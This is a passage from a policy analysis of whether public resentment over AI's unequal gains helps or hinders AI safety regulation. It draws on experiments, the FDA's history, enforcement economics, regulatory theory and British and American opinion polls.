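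Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, surveyed 3,986 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States in 2023, and invited them back ten days later to read either an article about Cambridge Analytica or a neutral one about a retailer. Those who read about the scandal became much angrier. On a five-point scale, their support for regulating technology companies was 0.32 points higher than the control group's in the United States and 0.10 higher in Britain. Across the four countries, how important the issue was to them personally rose by 0.44 points. People on the left and right reacted similarly. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% before the experiment to 50% after it.

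The researchers attribute nearly all of the effect to anger, but this is less certain than the effect itself because they randomised exposure to the article, not anger. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have annoyed readers as much as the original breach. The experiment concerned misuse of data rather than unequal gains, and the researchers measured opinions soon after people read the article. There is also some reason to doubt that existing resentment caused the effect, because people who were already angry at technology companies changed their opinions less than others did, as did those who already believed the economy was rigged. For these people, an AI scandal might mainly make a view they already hold more important to them.

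Salience also makes it risky for politicians to side with an industry. In Culpepper's account, Republicans in 2010 still disliked Dodd-Frank but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. An AI company caught hiding a dangerous test result could put its political allies in the same position.

Several writers apply parts of this argument to AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that jobs and children mobilised people more than extinction did in their message tests. They argue that campaigners should talk about these topics and use the resulting "policy demand" to win structural measures. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, calls for a coalition between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about corporate power. One of Tran's examples is the defeat of a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. Steve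 Bannon, a former Trump adviser, helped defeat it by calling it a giveaway to Silicon Valley. He objected to the industry's privileges, but the defeat also preserved state safety laws.

Anger over unfair gains may not strengthen oversight if AI becomes a partisan issue. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Culpepper and Lee found that Americans who relied on right-wing media mostly blamed its founder's morals, while those who relied on left-wing media blamed weak regulation. Americans of both parties thought the founder was guilty, but they did not share a demand for new rules. AI executives who fund or publicly support one party could divide public reactions to their own scandals in the same way.

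### Citizens who own shares

If anger over unfair gains produces regulation, sharing the gains might weaken that regulation. Under a public stake, where the state or a fund holds shares in AI companies for citizens, an order to halt a profitable model would cost both voters and the company money. Politicians who relied on income from the shares might be even more reluctant than voters to approve such an order.

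In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock, and writes that as their value grows, the benefits to Americans "will grow along with it". He argues that voting shares and board seats would let the government block harmful decisions. But officials with an interest in the share price would hold that power, and they might use it to protect dividends.

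Payments could also weaken the wish to punish. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, 51% of bystanders spent money to punish someone who had shared nothing, while about 70% spent money to compensate the person who had lost out. In six experiments in *An exploration of third parties’ preference for compensation over punishment*, bystanders tended to choose compensation when they could do either. If many people mainly want the losers compensated, a dividend could satisfy them without any new rules.

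Individual citizens would probably have only a weak financial motive to oppose safety rules. Suppose a fund held $1 trillion in AI shares for 340 million Americans and paid out 4% a year. Each person would receive about $118 a year, and a safety rule that cut the shares' value by 5% would cost them about $6 of that. Citizens would also suffer the harm from an AI disaster, whereas an ordinary investor's financial loss is limited to the value of the shares. The conflict of interest would be more serious if the fund grew large enough to cover people's living costs, because a rule that reduced its income could then make it hard for them to pay rent.

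### Anger at the wrong target

The main objection to this view is that angry voters may get rules about wealth or jobs that leave catastrophic risk untouched. The bonus tax of 2009 is a warning, and some AI proposals resemble it. Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" to help displaced workers, and Senator Josh Hawley has proposed copyright protections for artists. Either might be good policy, but neither would make developers test whether their models can help build a biological weapon. Politicians could tax AI companies, take credit with angry voters and postpone safety rules. This is more likely because, as Trippenbach and colleagues themselves found, the threat of extinction mobilises people least.

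Supporters reply that fears about AI safety and anger over unfair gains go together. Sanders begins with the fear that AI could come to function independently of humans, then discusses the wealth of its owners, and presents public ownership as an answer to both. Voters may see both problems as a few companies making decisions for everyone else. Relevant evidence includes a British survey question about whether regulation should rein in billionaires and experiments on whether worries about AI compete with one another.

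California's recent AI legislation partly supports the reply. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful models. SB 53, the narrower law that followed in 2025, combined transparency about catastrophic risk with whistleblower protection and a fund for public computing. Tran presents it as a compromise between groups with different worries about AI. But an expert working group shaped the bill and the AI company Anthropic endorsed it, so the law is weaker evidence that public anger got the safety rules passed than that such rules can be combined with other aims.

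## The view that safety rules can work without broad public consent

Airlines and banks mostly follow the rules on aircraft maintenance and bank capital, though few people could name one of those rules. Those who think AI safety rules can work the same way argue that a rule needs a sound legal basis, a regulator with enough skilled staff, and penalties large enough that breaking it isn't worthwhile. The public has to tolerate such a rule but doesn't have to believe in it. Unlike the taxpayers and conscripts Levi studied, the developers of the most capable AI models are few and well known, and they announce their products publicly. If that difference is decisive, resentment over AI's profits matters much less for enforcement than one would expect from the polls.

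### Quiet politics

Before studying how public anger over scandals can defeat lobbying, Culpepper wrote *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, which compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Voters rarely take an interest in the rules, even though takeovers lead to layoffs. Political parties and legislatures mostly stayed away, and managers shaped the rules themselves. Managers could do this because politicians defer to business expertise and often pass technical questions to committees on which managers sit.

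Culpepper calls policymaking that gets little public attention "quiet politics". The main finding of Culpepper's *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The philosophy blog post *Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which were a dull subject until the energy company Enron collapsed. After that, the usual private lobbying stopped working.

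Standards for testing AI models, like takeover rules, are technical and remote from daily life. This can help safety because specialists can settle how to test a model without political parties taking sides. Public campaigning may not help much, since in one experiment political messages about AI lowered people's willingness to act. Groups other than companies can also win without public attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) discusses research on Denmark, where powerful unions get results through private deals. Safety researchers who advise governments might do the same.

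But Culpepper also expects business to win most of these quiet contests, and AI developers know more about their models than anyone else involved. A law made this way could be easy to enforce because it requires very little. Developers might accept a strict rule that stops their rivals from skipping tests, but they would probably resist one that delayed everyone's products.

Companies are less able to resist regulation when they are divided. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that the British government would impose structural reforms on large banks, each bank began to worry about its own position instead of the banks' common interests. A government could exploit similar differences between AI developers. But the British banks split only after a very public crisis, so this is weak evidence that a government can divide companies without much public attention.

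### Regulators judged by results

Governments can also try to protect a rule by giving it to an agency that does not depend on the next election. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) argues that the main reason they do this today is credibility, though the usual explanations are that agencies have expertise and that politicians like to shift blame. An elected government cannot bind its successors, and it has little incentive to pursue policies that will succeed only after it has left office.

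Once a utility has built a power station, it can't move it, so politicians can please voters by forcing prices below cost. Utilities that expect this won't invest. Nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from doing this. AI safety has a similar problem. Testing delays products now, while its benefit is that disasters don't happen later, so every new government will be tempted to relax the rules.

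Majone wants agencies to remain under control. He thinks legislatures should give them narrow tasks and make them publish reasons for their decisions, which courts can then review. A narrow task also lets people judge an agency by its results. In his view, politicians should be able to overrule an agency, but only openly and with some political consequences for themselves. In Germany, the economics minister can approve a merger that the competition authority has blocked, but must first get the opinion of another independent body. Ministers rarely use this power.

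An AI safety agency can't easily point to disasters it prevented, but it could report how many dangerous flaws its tests found before release and how quickly companies fixed them. Majone also thinks that only elected politicians should resolve value conflicts that extend beyond an agency's field, for example when an environmental measure threatens jobs. Checking whether a developer ran its tests is within an AI safety agency's field, but ordering a halt to a widely used system probably isn't.

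Majone accepts that agencies need legitimacy. Politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy, so the agency has to convince people that it is the right body for the task. He disagrees with the consent view mainly about how an agency does this.

Majone's design has lost much of its legal basis in the United States. He cites *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that prevented presidents from removing members of certain commissions over policy disagreements. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and upheld President Trump's dismissal of a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who carry out the law must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people. The decision also casts doubt on protections at many other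 agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), although the Court left the Federal Reserve's status open. An American AI regulator with real enforcement powers would therefore probably answer to whoever is president. Other countries have more room to shield regulatory decisions from politics, and Switzerland even removed its cantons' vetoes over nuclear waste sites.

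### How the FDA gained its power

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, became powerful without the legal protection that the Federal Trade Commission had. The FDA belongs to a government department, and the president can dismiss its head. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that the agency's independence came from its reputation with Congress, scientists, drug companies and the public.

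For three decades after the 1906 law that created it, the FDA had weak powers and mostly policed false labels and adulterated products. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, dissolved in a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The mixture killed more than 100 people. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company had checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance.

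*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the recall. Massengill's first telegrams asked for the product back without mentioning that it could kill, and the FDA made the company send a stronger warning. Almost all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles, sometimes by going through thousands of sales slips. One salesman in Texas revealed where his had gone only after state authorities jailed him. The searchers recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the product because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

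So far, this supports the view that law and staff matter most. The FDA got dangerous bottles out of people's homes because it had enough inspectors and the label happened to be wrong. But a bill to strengthen the FDA had stalled until the deaths led Congress to pass it in 1938, with a new requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says that scholars of regulation commonly describe this sequence of disaster, outcry and law. Carpenter thinks this account leaves out how much the FDA and its allies did to prepare the law and shape the story. According to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review of Carpenter's book by a former FDA employee, the 1937 deaths got little press coverage at first because most of the victims were Black men. Public sympathy grew after a government report highlighted the death of a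 young white girl. Ballentine instead describes many children among the victims and warnings in newspapers and on the radio. In both accounts, officials had been asking for more power before anyone died.

The 1962 law is a clearer example. The FDA had helped draft a bill, but it was failing in Congress. Staff on a Senate subcommittee then leaked to the *Washington Post* that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. The *Post* published the story in July, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. By October, Congress had given the FDA power to demand evidence that drugs worked and to regulate clinical research.

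Public attention faded within months, but the powers it helped to create have lasted for decades. The FDA used these powers to decide what counted as evidence, including the phases of clinical trials, and other countries copied its methods. An AI regulator that defined an adequate test for dangerous abilities could gain similar influence without most citizens noticing.

This everyday work doesn't seem to require broad public confidence. In 2000, 61% of Americans thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the agency responded slowly to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, 36% did. Yet its staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, largely because drug companies pay fees for reviews, and it became the world's fastest reviewer of new drugs. Those fees also made people suspect that the agency served the industry,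 so they are an awkward model for an AI regulator.

Public trust has not protected the FDA from politicians either. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026), about three-quarters of Americans trusted the FDA and the two other main federal health agencies in February 2024. After the change of administration in 2025, the FDA lost an estimated 15% of its staff, and trust in the three agencies fell to between 60% and 62% by February 2026. Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) reported in November that the agency was still short of staff. That month the White House withdrew its nominee to lead the FDA because Senate Republicans were wavering, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support from Senate* (2026). The FDA kept its formal powers but had fewer people to use them. This is a problem for the consent view, because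 the cuts began when trust was fairly high, and for the view that law and capacity are enough, because hostile politicians can remove capacity without changing the law.

### What a fine has to outweigh

Supporters of this view expect companies to comply when breaking a rule costs more than it gains. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in 1968:

Expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

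A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the expected penalty. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month, and can release a model a month early by skipping a required test. Assume the early release raises that month's revenue by 2%, and half of the extra revenue is profit. The company gains about $42 million. If the maximum fine is $1 million, California's limit for one violation of its 2025 law, and the chance of detection is 50%, the expected penalty is $500,000, and the gain is more than 80 times larger. Even if detection were certain, the company would still gain about $41 million after paying the fine.

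These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. With the same profit margin and chance of detection, early release would be profitable if it raised the month's revenue by more than about 0.024%. In the original example, the fine would have to exceed $83 million to remove the incentive to release early. A maximum fine of 1% of annual revenue, or $500 million, would be enough if the regulator imposed it.

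The calculation leaves out other costs of being caught. A regulator might count several violations, customers might leave, and victims of an accident might sue. An order to stop selling could cost far more than the fine. At the same profit margin, a two-day halt to all sales would cost this company about $137 million, or nearly $70 million after allowing for the 50% chance of detection. The gain from an early release may also be smaller, because the company might have earned some of that revenue later anyway.

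In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. Real managers may not respond that way, since the size of the penalty made no difference to the nursing home executives Braithwaite and Makkai studied. Drug approval largely avoids the problem, because a company has to bring its evidence to the FDA before it can sell a drug. When AI rules rely on companies to report their own tests, a regulator is much less likely to find out what the companies skipped.

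### Cooperation backed by a threat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and become tougher only if a company doesn't cooperate. Some managers want to obey the law, and heavy-handed enforcement can make them resentful. Others will cheat if they can, and a regulator often can't tell which kind it is dealing with.

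Ayres and Braithwaite pictured this as a pyramid. Most enforcement takes place at the base, through advice and persuasion. Warnings, civil fines and criminal penalties come next, and at the top the regulator suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Persuasion works better when the company knows the regulator can escalate to the top of the pyramid. A regulator whose only penalty is drastic is in a weak position, because everyone knows it won't close a company over a late report.

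This approach suits AI, where inspectors depend on the company's engineers. It also makes the $1 million limit look worse, because a developer has little reason to take the earlier conversations seriously if small fines are the strongest penalty available.

Regular cooperation can also make regulators too friendly with the companies they oversee. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups access to the same information as the regulator and a place in negotiations. These groups could then bring some public oversight into quiet politics by challenging weak settlements, even ones most voters had never heard of.

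The sanctions at the top of the pyramid still depend on politicians. Majone describes the first head of Britain's water pollution regulator, the National Rivers Authority, who allegedly resigned because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency. An AI developer with millions of customers could apply far more pressure than a textile firm, and a regulator that tried to switch off its system would need ministers willing to defend the order to those customers.

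## What polls show about who gains from AI and who wants it regulated

A minister who halts a popular AI system will have to defend the order to voters, and polls give some idea of how they would react. Polls also provide a rough test of the arguments about unfair gains. People who expect the rich to collect AI's benefits should be less willing than others to let a government regulate it if resentment undermines safety rules, and should want stricter rules than others if resentment strengthens oversight.

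### Who people expect to gain

The most detailed evidence comes from the British survey in *UK Compass*, also titled *What the UK public thinks about AI*. Diffusion and CPS Insights ran the survey, and YouGov questioned 2,911 adults for them between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The effective sample after weighting was 2,774, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. The survey found that 68% expected the wealthiest households and corporations to gain most from AI, while only 10% expected the working or middle class to. Focus group participants repeatedly expressed the same view in April 2026. One replied "Not us. Just the billionaires" when the moderator asked who would benefit.

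Some of this pessimism probably has little to do with AI. In the same survey, 62% of respondents said being given opportunities decides success in Britain, and 27% said hard work does. Someone who thinks the whole economy favours the well connected will expect the same of any new technology. News of an AI company's profits may not change that person's mind much, just as the Cambridge Analytica article had less effect on people who already thought the economy was rigged.

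American polls from 2026 measure this less directly. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June, 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% expected it to narrow the gap. But someone could expect poor countries to fall behind while ordinary Americans do well. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes a Blue Rose Research poll in which 64% thought that things in America are "rigged for the elite", which is a complaint about the country in general.

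Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,840 voters in which 78% expected AI to raise unemployment, but 51% thought it would improve their own daily lives. The belief that AI's gains will be unfair is therefore better documented in Britain than in the United States.

### How many people want rules

In both countries, support for regulation is very high. In *UK Compass*, 85% of respondents preferred stronger laws, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Similarly, 78% preferred giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, while 10% preferred trusting companies to manage safety. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes another British poll, conducted in late 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI. Of the 1,928 adults polled, 82%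 supported mandatory safety testing and 89% thought the government or regulators should be able to halt AI tools that cause harm.

American results are similar. In September 2026, 91% of adults thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A few days later, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported on a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers.

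People who want AI regulated may be thinking of job losses, deepfakes or copyright, and may have no opinion about testing models for dangerous abilities. The questions closest to AI safety regulation come from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults. In it, 89% favoured making companies publish their safety test results, the same share favoured independent reviews of the most powerful models, and 81% favoured letting the government block a system that poses a risk. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most four percentage points on each question.

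The British survey also tested whether people want safety rules in particular. Respondents listened to recorded messages and moved a dial to show how persuasive they found each moment. A message about preventing runaway AI scored lowest of the five, and some people in the focus groups dismissed the idea as scaremongering. A message about an independent regulator did much better. When the speaker proposed giving the regulator legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, scores rose by 11 to 18 points within twelve seconds in all six groups the researchers had sorted the public into. People seem to like the idea of a regulator that can switch off dangerous systems, even if they are unconvinced by warnings about runaway AI.

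### Wanting rules from people one distrusts

The same surveys that find strong demand for rules also find very little trust in the people who would make the rules or have to follow them:

| Survey | Support for rules | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| *UK Compass*, December 2025 | 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe | 80% distrust the government's ability to control AI |
| Parker, late 2025 | 89% say independent regulation is important | 84% worry that government will put the technology sector before the public |
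| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% want independent safety standards even if they slow development | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 81% want the government to be able to block risky systems | 43% think companies' own proposals for rules are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% think they are genuine |

Of the British respondents, 48% said they did not trust the government at all to control AI. In separate research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 59% distrusted government in general. In the US, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of people in the AP-NORC survey disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party would handle it better.

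Distrust of politicians does not extend to every public body. In the British survey, independent regulators had the best reputation of any institution or person tested, with a net score of +26 (the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one). AI companies scored −24, or −33 when described as "US" AI companies. The AI Security Institute, the government team that tests advanced models, scored −8, but 54% of people had no opinion of it. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so the +26 reflects goodwill towards independent regulators in general. An AI regulator could lose that goodwill, particularly if people came to believe that the industry had written its rules.

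Americans give different answers about who should handle AI safety depending on how pollsters describe the role. In Verasight's April survey, 43% thought the companies should be primarily responsible for AI safety, while 28% chose the government and 26% an independent body. In June, 49% thought the government should have the final say in a dispute over safety, and only 15% chose the companies. These results are consistent if people think companies should be responsible for making their products safe but shouldn't decide whether they have done so. In the June survey, 30% trusted the government more than the AI company Anthropic to judge a model's safety, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% picked neither. At the time, the government and Anthropic were in a public dispute about one of the company's models.

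The survey by Sargent and colleagues, cited earlier for its finding that Americans prefer multinational and public-private partnerships, is weaker evidence on this point than it first appears. Of the 2,000 adults questioned in March and April 2025, 48% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems ten out of ten. But the follow-up question was about whom people would trust to "manage and operate" such systems, not regulate them. A person might want an international consortium to run a powerful AI system and a national agency to inspect it. The most popular answer was "none of the above", which the researchers interpret as having no opinion, although it could equally come from people who distrust every option.

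One of their results does suggest that the choice of overseer matters to people who care most about safety. Respondents who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms. They were also more likely to choose the US government, but the increase was smaller.

### Do the two beliefs go together?

None of these polls reports how support for regulation differs between people who expect the rich to gain and everyone else. *UK Compass* has already collected the answers needed to tabulate this comparison.

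The published totals do limit how much the two views can overlap. About 15% of the British respondents did not choose stronger laws. If all of them were among the 68% who expected the wealthy to benefit, 53% of the sample would hold both views, and 78% of those who expected the wealthy to benefit would still want stronger laws. If none of them were, everyone who expected the wealthy to benefit would want stronger laws, compared with about half of everyone else. The survey therefore rules out widespread opposition to regulation among people who think AI's gains will be unfair, but it doesn't show whether they want regulation more or less than other people do.

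Comparisons between groups are weak evidence that people who expect AI's gains to be unequal want more regulation. In the British survey, 9% of White British respondents thought AI would benefit working people, compared with 18% of ethnic minority respondents, and 86% of White British respondents wanted strong regulation, compared with 79% of ethnic minority respondents. In the United States, 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that AI would widen the gap between countries. Democrats were also more likely to want significant regulation in Verasight's April survey, by 65% to 54%. But these groups differ in many other ways. Ethnic minority respondents in Britain were more excited about AI and more likely to have used it, and Democrats and Republicans disagreed about regulating business long before AI.

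The six groups in the British survey seem to offer better evidence, though the way they were formed limits it. The researchers used a statistical method to sort people by patterns in their answers about who gains from AI, concern, trust and the pace of development. The Pragmatic Sceptics (educated, frequent users of AI who worry about it) and the Alarmed Populists (older on average, and almost all worried) mostly expect the wealthy to gain, and at least 94% of each group want stronger laws. But a group defined partly by its worry about AI will naturally want stricter laws, whatever it thinks about who gains. The Hopeful Regulators also strongly favour regulation, although they were the most likely to think working people could benefit from AI, at 24%.

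*UK Compass* bases its boldest conclusion about unfair gains on a separate question, which asked people to choose between curbing the "unchecked power of billionaires" and backing businesses and engineers so that the economy grows. Overall, 63.5% chose the first option and 27.1% chose the second. Most supporters of the Greens (90% to 6%), Labour (62% to 31%) and the right-wing populist party Reform UK (55% to 34%) chose the first option, while Conservatives were almost evenly split. The report recommends that campaigners present AI regulation as a way to rein in technology billionaires, since this appeals to voters who agree about little else.

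But the options, as the report gives them, mention neither AI nor rules. People who chose the first one may have been thinking about taxes, newspaper owners or political donations. The result shows that many British people of different parties dislike the power of the very rich, but not that describing an AI law as a curb on billionaires would win it more votes. To find that out, researchers would have to describe the same law to two randomly chosen groups and mention billionaires to only one.

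The billionaire option was less popular than government powers to investigate and halt AI systems, which 78% chose. The two questions offered different alternatives, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a plain question about safety attracts more people than one about wealth. The survey also tested a "wealth" argument and a "takeover" argument for regulation, and each easily beat a pro-innovation reply. The takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups, where one would expect anger at the rich to be most persuasive.

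### Trust and support in seven countries

A larger study by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, looked more directly at who supports regulation. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States and asked them how strongly they agreed, on a scale from one to seven, that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

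With other characteristics held constant, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored about 0.6 points higher on support for regulation than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Support was also higher among people who were older, richer, more educated or more knowledgeable about AI. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms made a significant difference. In an alternative analysis that looked only at whether people agreed at all, those with high trust in technology firms were slightly more likely to support regulation. This fits poorly with the idea that hostility to the companies drives the demand for rules.

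This analysis has limits. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan it in advance and describe it as exploratory. They did not ask respondents who gains from AI, and a person can trust a company to be competent while thinking its owners take too much. They also held perceived risk constant. If distrust of companies or governments makes people want rules by making AI seem more dangerous, the analysis would attribute the whole effect to perceived risk and make distrust look irrelevant.

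The main part of the study was an experiment in which each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They were only about three points more likely to choose one if governments rather than firms would write the rules, and people in Brazil slightly preferred the firms. The preference for government rules was stronger among people with high trust in government and weaker among people with high trust in technology firms. Trust seems to affect whom people want to write the rules more than whether they want any.

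### What this means for the view that rules need consent

These results count against one version of the consent view, which holds that people who distrust the government will not want it to regulate AI. The British totals alone make this implausible, because even if everyone who did not choose stronger laws also distrusted the government, 81% of the distrustful would still want stronger laws. A legislature with a poor reputation can therefore pass an AI safety law without defying public opinion.

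The main claim of the consent view is harder to test with polls because it concerns what happens after a law passes. Levi's theory, for example, is about people's willingness to accept a burden when an authority demands it, and hardly anyone in these surveys has had to accept one because of an AI safety rule. Lundgren and Tallberg write that regulation in line with public preferences is more likely to secure compliance and last politically, but they take this from earlier research, and their own survey measured only preferences. Their findings do support a narrower worry about who holds the power to halt an AI system. An order to halt one might meet less resistance from the public if it came from an independent regulator rather than a minister, even when people wanted both to have that power.

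*UK Compass* makes the stronger claim that people who worry about AI turn to the Greens if they still believe the state can act, and to Reform if they have given up on it. If so, distrust could eventually put rules at risk by strengthening parties that reject the institutions behind them. But the report's own regional figures don't support this very well. Reform's support rose most in Scotland, by 21 points, although 51% of Scots had no trust at all in the government on AI, close to the national average. In the East Midlands, where 64% had no trust, Reform gained 11 points. Among the Pragmatic Sceptics, only 10% trusted the government to control AI, yet 40% intended to vote Green. Voters were also leaving Labour for many other reasons at the time, and they cared far more about the cost of living and immigration than about AI.

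### How much weight the polls can bear

People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, especially when they haven't thought much about the subject. This is a weakness of Lundgren and Tallberg's question about whether AI requires regulation, and of many of the items that Parker reports. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents also failed an attention check, although it was a demanding one, and the results of the experiment were slightly stronger among those who passed. In the paired comparisons, people chose the proposal listed first 56% of the time, but the order was random, so this didn't distort the results.

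But agreement bias can't explain most of the support for regulation. *UK Compass* made people choose between two reasonable-sounding positions and still found large majorities for government powers. Americans also want some industries regulated more than others. When Verasight asked voters about several industries in April, AI came second only to pharmaceuticals in the share who wanted significant regulation, well ahead of social media and above casinos and sports betting.

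A more serious problem is that most of the questions do not mention a cost that respondents would feel. For the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast, the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes something closer to a benefit. In the British survey, support for protection was weaker when the alternative offered something people want. On whether the National Health Service should share anonymised health records with trusted researchers and companies to develop treatments, 48% were against and 41% in favour, whereas government oversight of AI companies had 78% support and 10% opposition. A national digital identity that would make it easier to use services still had 35% in favour, with 51% against. These questions were about privacy, and support for safety measures might hold up better. But 78% might not still back the power to halt an AI system if it booked their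 medical appointments or did half of their work.

Forced choices avoid agreement bias but let pollsters write loaded options. In the Blue Rose poll, 55% chose the view that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates, over the view that companies should profit as much as the free market allows. Neither option fits someone who wants compensation for workers but doesn't mind large profits, or someone who would simply tax the profits. Gizmodo reports the result as a finding about inequality, but it may mostly reflect concern about jobs.

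Sponsors affect which questions a poll includes and how its results are described. Parker is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute and uses its poll to argue for stricter rules, while *UK Compass* ends with advice to campaigners on how to name a villain. *UK Compass* also says that support for AI regulation rose from 62% to 72% in an earlier tracking survey. According to Parker, the survey question was whether laws and regulation would make people more comfortable with AI, which is not quite the same as supporting regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll and AP-NORC have no obvious stake in AI regulation and found majorities of a similar size, so the sponsors probably didn't create the overall pattern. The sponsors' choices matter more for the details, such as whether an argument about billionaires works better than one about safety.

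Answers can even change during a survey. *UK Compass* asked people some questions about AI twice, showing them information about AI companies' reputations in between. Support for regulation rose in almost every group the second time. That suggests some of these opinions are loosely held, though people may also have become surer of their views as they thought about the subject.

These polls also confirm that few people see AI as a top issue. When the British survey asked which issues mattered most, 29% named the cost of living, 23% immigration and 17% the health service, while AI was in the low single digits. In the Blue Rose poll, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's over the previous year.

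Supporters of regulation seem to be more politically active than its opponents. In Verasight's April survey, 71% of people who had voted in a primary election wanted significant regulation, compared with 57% of all respondents. In Britain, 57% of the Alarmed Populists had signed a petition in the past year, while 45% of the Market Optimists, the group most sympathetic to the industry, had taken no political action at all. But the petitions could have been about anything, and people who sign petitions about hospitals or immigration will not necessarily sign one about testing AI models.

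## What experiments show when people are told AI's gains are unequal

Survey experiments can come closer than polls to showing whether people want stronger AI laws because of who they think will gain from the technology. Researchers randomly assign some people to read about AI's winners and losers and others to read something else, then compare the two groups' answers. Most experiments on AI and automation so far concern job losses, and the few messages about unequal gains usually include predictions of job losses too.

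### How people judge a firm that automates

Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, tested what makes automation seem fair. In March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, they asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to judge an imaginary manufacturer that was introducing new technology. One-sixth read only about the downsides, in the words of a long-serving employee who expected up to 150 people to lose their jobs and the rest to accept lower pay. Another sixth read that prices could fall and that some jobs would be lost and others created. Everyone else saw four tables with specific changes in prices, jobs and wages, which the researchers varied at random.

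People then rated, from one to five, how far they agreed that the firm's decision was fair. The average was 3.23 among those who read only about costs, 3.68 among those who read the vague account of costs and benefits, and 3.37 among those who saw the tables. The vague account probably scored highest because people imagined a better outcome than the tables showed. In the average table, prices fell by 21% but the firm ended up with 33 fewer workers.

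The same people gave their views on eight policies, including retraining, a basic income and a tax on automation. Retraining was the most popular in every group. Support for each policy was about the same whichever version people had read, even though the information changed their opinion of the firm by almost half a point. But every group read about lost jobs, and there was no comparison group that read nothing, so the experiment could not have detected a rise in support that was equal across all three versions.

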